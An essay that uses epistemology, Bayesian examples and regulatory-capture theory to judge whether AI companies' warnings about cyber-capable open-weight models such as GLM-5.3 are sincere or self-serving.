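Textbooks may exaggerate how often people reason this badly. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes a climate scientist who told an audience that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock suggested that people usually make such remarks to warn listeners to examine an argument carefully, and the scientist agreed that this was the point. Hitchcock thinks such a remark is legitimate, but that it would be wrong to treat bias as proof that a claim is false. Woods, in *Lightening up on the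 Ad Hominem*, similarly accepts doubts about a speaker's good faith if the doubter is ready to drop them.

It can be hard to judge a warning by its evidence rather than its source. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has often heard that AI warnings are a business tactic might therefore also discount CAISI's test results, even though CAISI is a government body and sells no models.

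A speaker's business motive matters most when people can't check the warning themselves. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests. But in April 2026 only selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, so most people had to take Anthropic's word for how dangerous it was.

### What an interested speaker's word is worth

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what qualified people think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman considers interests among the easiest of these to learn about.

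Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have mostly sponsored studies of drugs they expected to do well, so the gap could have arisen without anyone lying. Even so, a favourable result from a company study is weaker evidence than an unfavourable one.

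The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a new model poses a serious risk, and that a company that profits from alarm would warn 90% of the time if the risk is real and 60% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is real in 300, and the company warns in 270 of them. It also warns in 420 of the other 700. Since 270 of its 690 warnings are correct, hearing one should raise your estimate from 30% to 39%.

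A report of danger from a neutral tester would raise the estimate much further. If the tester reports danger 80% of the time when the risk is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, it would do so in 240 of the 300 real cases and 70 of the 700 others. The chance that the risk is real would then be 240 out of 310, or 77%. The table also includes a company that profits from reassurance and so rarely warns. All the numbers are invented.

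| Speaker | Warns if the risk is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance of a real risk after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Neutral tester | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Profits from reassurance | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

The neutral tester misses more real risks, but its warning is stronger evidence because it raises far fewer false alarms. The table also shows that a company's silence is quite reassuring if the company profits from alarm, but only weak evidence of safety if it profits from reassurance.

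Warnings from several biased speakers can together be good evidence if the speakers reach their views independently. Five independent warnings from companies like the first one would raise the estimate to 76%, almost as much as one report from the neutral tester. But Goldman shows that a second speaker adds no evidence if they are as likely to repeat the first speaker's claim when it is false as when it is true. OpenAI and Anthropic share a commercial interest, so their agreement about open-weight models is weaker evidence than two independent warnings. The same caution applies to Nvidia's letter. Some of its more than 270 signatories may have studied the evidence, while others may have signed because a supplier or investor had.

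### What theories of regulation predict

In a 1971 article, the economist George Stigler challenged the idea that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Companies might seek a licensing rule, for instance, because it keeps out new competitors. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but people now closely associate the article with that idea. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket says that Stigler's central claim is too strong, and Stigler himself allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry.

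Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how self-interested and sincere people can support the same rule. In 1976 Yandle took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations and was surprised to find that companies didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some feared his office would get rid of them. He compared this with laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. According to Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014), Yandle later wrote that lasting social regulation needs demand from both kinds of group.

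The theory also applies to people who oppose regulation. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (Dudley, 2018) uses it to explain the deregulation of the time, and finds that the moral arguments that succeed can vary greatly between administrations. In the dispute over open weights, safety researchers and sellers of closed models both want limits on dangerous releases, while chip sellers and academics who study model weights both want to prevent premature limits. The theory doesn't show which side is right, because a Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness no matter how much bootleggers earn from it.

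Research on AI suggests companies more often try to weaken rules than to strengthen them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a rule that protects hospitals and also enriches Anthropic isn't capture. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, and most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them said AI developers weren't yet seeking protection from rivals because they hadn't commercialised their products. That reason no longer applies to Anthropic, which was profitable when it filed for its stock market listing. Most of the experts didn't think US policy had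 been captured. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture.

Later studies suggest the same. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched 100 articles about four political events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate influence. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. This shows which arguments companies use, but not how often those arguments succeed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes submissions to the US government in which OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership and Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment.

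In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US regulations and requests for information about AI to see whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study covers only written comments, so companies could still have more influence in private meetings. Tran and colleagues also note that a rule matching one group's wishes doesn't by itself prove that the group captured the regulator.

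The theories can be compared with what companies have done, along with the simpler explanation that the people giving the warnings mean them:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stigler's theory | Leading companies seek rules that smaller rivals can't afford | Google and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, and Anthropic's June 2026 framework would exempt small developers |
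| Yandle's theory | Sincere and self-interested groups support the same policy | Both sides of the dispute include such groups |
| Recent research on AI | Companies mostly seek weak rules, exemptions or no rules | Nvidia's letter opposes "premature restrictions", and critics found Anthropic's October draft bill too weak |
| Sincere concern | Companies support rules that would also restrict them | Amodei's November proposals would let the government block Anthropic's own models |

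SB 1047 is the clearest problem for a simple version of Stigler's theory. The AI Now Institute says that large parts of the tech industry fought the bill "with all their might". The theory could explain this opposition if companies resist rules they didn't write. But if it can explain both support for a costly rule and opposition to it, a company's position is little help in judging its motives. Amodei's proposals are ambiguous too, because a general slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead.

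### Whether neutral testers find the same thing

In the invented example, the company that profited from alarm would have issued a warning in 60% of the cases where there was no danger. Nobody can measure that figure for a real company, but its record can help us estimate it. Evidence from neutral testers is better, because it lets us rely less on the company's word.

Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 can build working exploits is well supported. CAISI, Epoch AI and the security firm Irregular all found strong hacking ability in their own tests, and none of them sells a competing model. However, CAISI's overall assessment was less alarming than Anthropic's.

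Hugging Face's claim that GLM-5.2 helped it investigate a break-in comes from its own staff. The account is detailed and OpenAI confirmed the attack, but no neutral party has repeated the log analysis with several models.

Even a successful replication may not settle the main dispute. CAISI can measure how many exploits GLM-5.3 builds, but not how many criminals will use it or how quickly hospitals will install fixes. A tester with no product to sell can still have other interests. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that this government was considering pre-release reviews of powerful models after its officials had mocked the idea. The change suggests that the government's views weren't fixed, but doesn't show why they changed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) points out that the UK's AISI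 often keeps its results secret, so the published ones may not be typical.

### Whether the speaker bears a cost

A warning is more convincing if the speaker gives up something that a dishonest speaker wouldn't. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. But in announcing this, it also told potential customers that it had an exceptionally capable model, and nine weeks later it released the similarly capable Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards. Anthropic gave up nothing obvious when it warned about GLM-5.3, because that is a competitor's product.

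Anthropic has accepted costs in a different dispute. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes Anthropic's court case over the Defense Department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The dispute raised questions such as whether language models should control lethal autonomous weapons. This is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't always put sales first, but it has little bearing on whether the company's warnings about open weights are correct.

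Z.ai's decision to delay the GLM-5.3 weights looks like stronger evidence, because an open-weight developer admitted that its own model might be dangerous. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't fully independent.

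The delay also came with a product launch. Z.ai was already selling access to the model, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that it also released OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities. Z.ai's description of the model was both a warning and an advertisement. Cornelißen reports that Z.ai listed GLM-5.3's score on ExploitGym as 130 with a six-hour limit, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.

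A warning from a company that profits from reassurance could be much weaker evidence if warnings also help it sell security products. In the table, the company's warning raises the chance of a real risk to 81%, assuming it would give a false warning only 2% of the time. If the security business increased that rate to 15%, the warning would raise the chance to only 36%.

Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered the model's score. This makes the removal harder to explain as advertising for the model's abilities, but Moonshot may still have hoped to reassure regulators or cautious customers.

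### Whether the concern came before the interest

In February 2018 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" with 24 co-authors. They worked for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and sold no models. The report predicted that AI would make some cyberattacks cheaper and more common, and suggested that researchers reconsider how openly they publish. Amodei and Clark helped found Anthropic three years later, so their concern can't have started as a way to protect its sales.

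Among the advocates of openness, Mozilla has a similarly long record. It published its browser's source code in 1998, long before it signed Nvidia's letter about open weights. Meta's record is less reassuring because its support for open models weakened as its business plans changed.

People who held a view before they had a financial stake in it can still become biased later. Those who worry about misuse may build a business around closed models, which then gives them a reason not to change their minds. Someone who believed in open-source software in the 1990s might likewise build a company on it and be slow to notice where model weights differ from code. An old belief may also have been about something else. Mozilla's experience with browser code doesn't show that it is safe to publish a model that can attack browsers.

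### Whether the rule follows capability or names rivals

You would expect a company worried about what models can do to propose rules that apply to every model with the same abilities. Amodei's request for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, fits this expectation. His request for tighter chip controls is harder to judge, because he gives a security reason for singling out China, but the controls would also slow Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI does worse, because it named DeepSeek when it suggested banning some Chinese models.

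Some advocates of openness have asked for exemptions that would cover their own products. Yew and Judge report that Google asked the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that the final law exempts many open-source systems. They add that the vague meaning of "open source" lets companies define it to suit themselves, but they don't argue that openness has no real benefits. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047, though it said developers should have adequate safeguards. An exemption based on how a developer releases a model could treat a harmless model the same as one skilled at hacking.

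A rule can also hurt rivals without naming them. Suppose a law restricted any model that completed at least 10% of its attempts at an exploit-building test. The law would cover both GLM-5.3, which scored 12% in Anthropic's results, and Mythos Preview, which scored 14%. If the law required developers to monitor every user, Anthropic could comply by keeping its model on its own servers, but Z.ai could comply only by not publishing the weights. That difference may be justified, because nobody can monitor a private copy. To judge the rule, we'd need to know whether monitoring prevents enough attacks to make up for what defenders lose.

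### Whether predictions are specific and scored

Companies that often exaggerate should build up a record of failed predictions, but only if those predictions are clear enough to check. In April, Anthropic warned of severe consequences but set no threshold for what would count as severe, so nobody can check whether the warning was right.

Nathan Lambert's more optimistic prediction set none either, but he publicly reconsidered it after the vulnerabilities of October 2026. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested heavily in AI, made a claim that was easier to check, that researchers had "resolved" the problem of understanding how models work internally. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* says that this claim was false and that Andreessen's lobbyists were spreading it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* still found that production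 systems made little use of methods for understanding models' inner workings. That is a reason to examine the firm's other technical claims carefully, though it doesn't show that they are false.

A useful forecast would give a date, a threshold and a probability. Anthropic and Nvidia could each state the chance that, by the end of 2027, investigators will trace at least three attacks costing more than $100 million each to privately run open-weight models. Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a lower score is better. If investigators trace fewer than three, a company that gave an 80% chance scores 0.64 and one that gave 20% scores 0.04. One good forecast could be luck, so each company would need to make many.

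A good warning can still score badly. If Anthropic warns software makers and they fix the flaws, the fixes may prevent the attacks it predicted. Attacks with private copies may also go unrecognised, which would favour forecasters who predicted few of them. Companies could reduce these problems by forecasting things that are easier to observe, such as how soon an open-weight model will reach a certain score or how quickly maintainers will fix reported flaws.

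### Whether critics face the same questions

A test of whether Anthropic's warnings protect its sales should also examine what its accusers sell. According to older figures from Transformer, about thirty lobbyists worked for Meta, which Transformer described as an opponent of AI regulation, and IBM had around ten full-time lobbyists working on AI. Lobbying doesn't show that Meta or IBM was wrong, or that Anthropic's warnings are false.

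In his account of "you too" arguments, Hitchcock thinks it is fair to point out an apparent conflict between what critics say and what they do, because they then have to explain it. But the explanation may be good, and the conflict doesn't prove them wrong. Meta can fairly ask why Anthropic wants rules that Anthropic's business model makes easier to follow, and Anthropic can ask why Meta kept its best models closed after recommending open models for everyone's safety.

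Some answers may be better than others, even when everyone is asked the same questions. Goldman says a novice may prefer the expert with the weaker conflict of interest, but notes that both experts often have one. It is hard to say whether Anthropic gains more from alarm than Nvidia gains from reassurance, because nobody outside the companies knows how much a particular rule would change their sales.

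Comparing what each company lets other people check is easier. Anthropic could give a neutral laboratory the attacks that bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards, and the laboratory could try those and new ones on both Claude and GLM-5.3. Z.ai could let the same laboratory examine a random sample of the flaws in its public ledger, including some whose details are still secret. Either company might have a legitimate reason to refuse, such as protecting software that still has no fix, but a confidential check would meet most of that concern.
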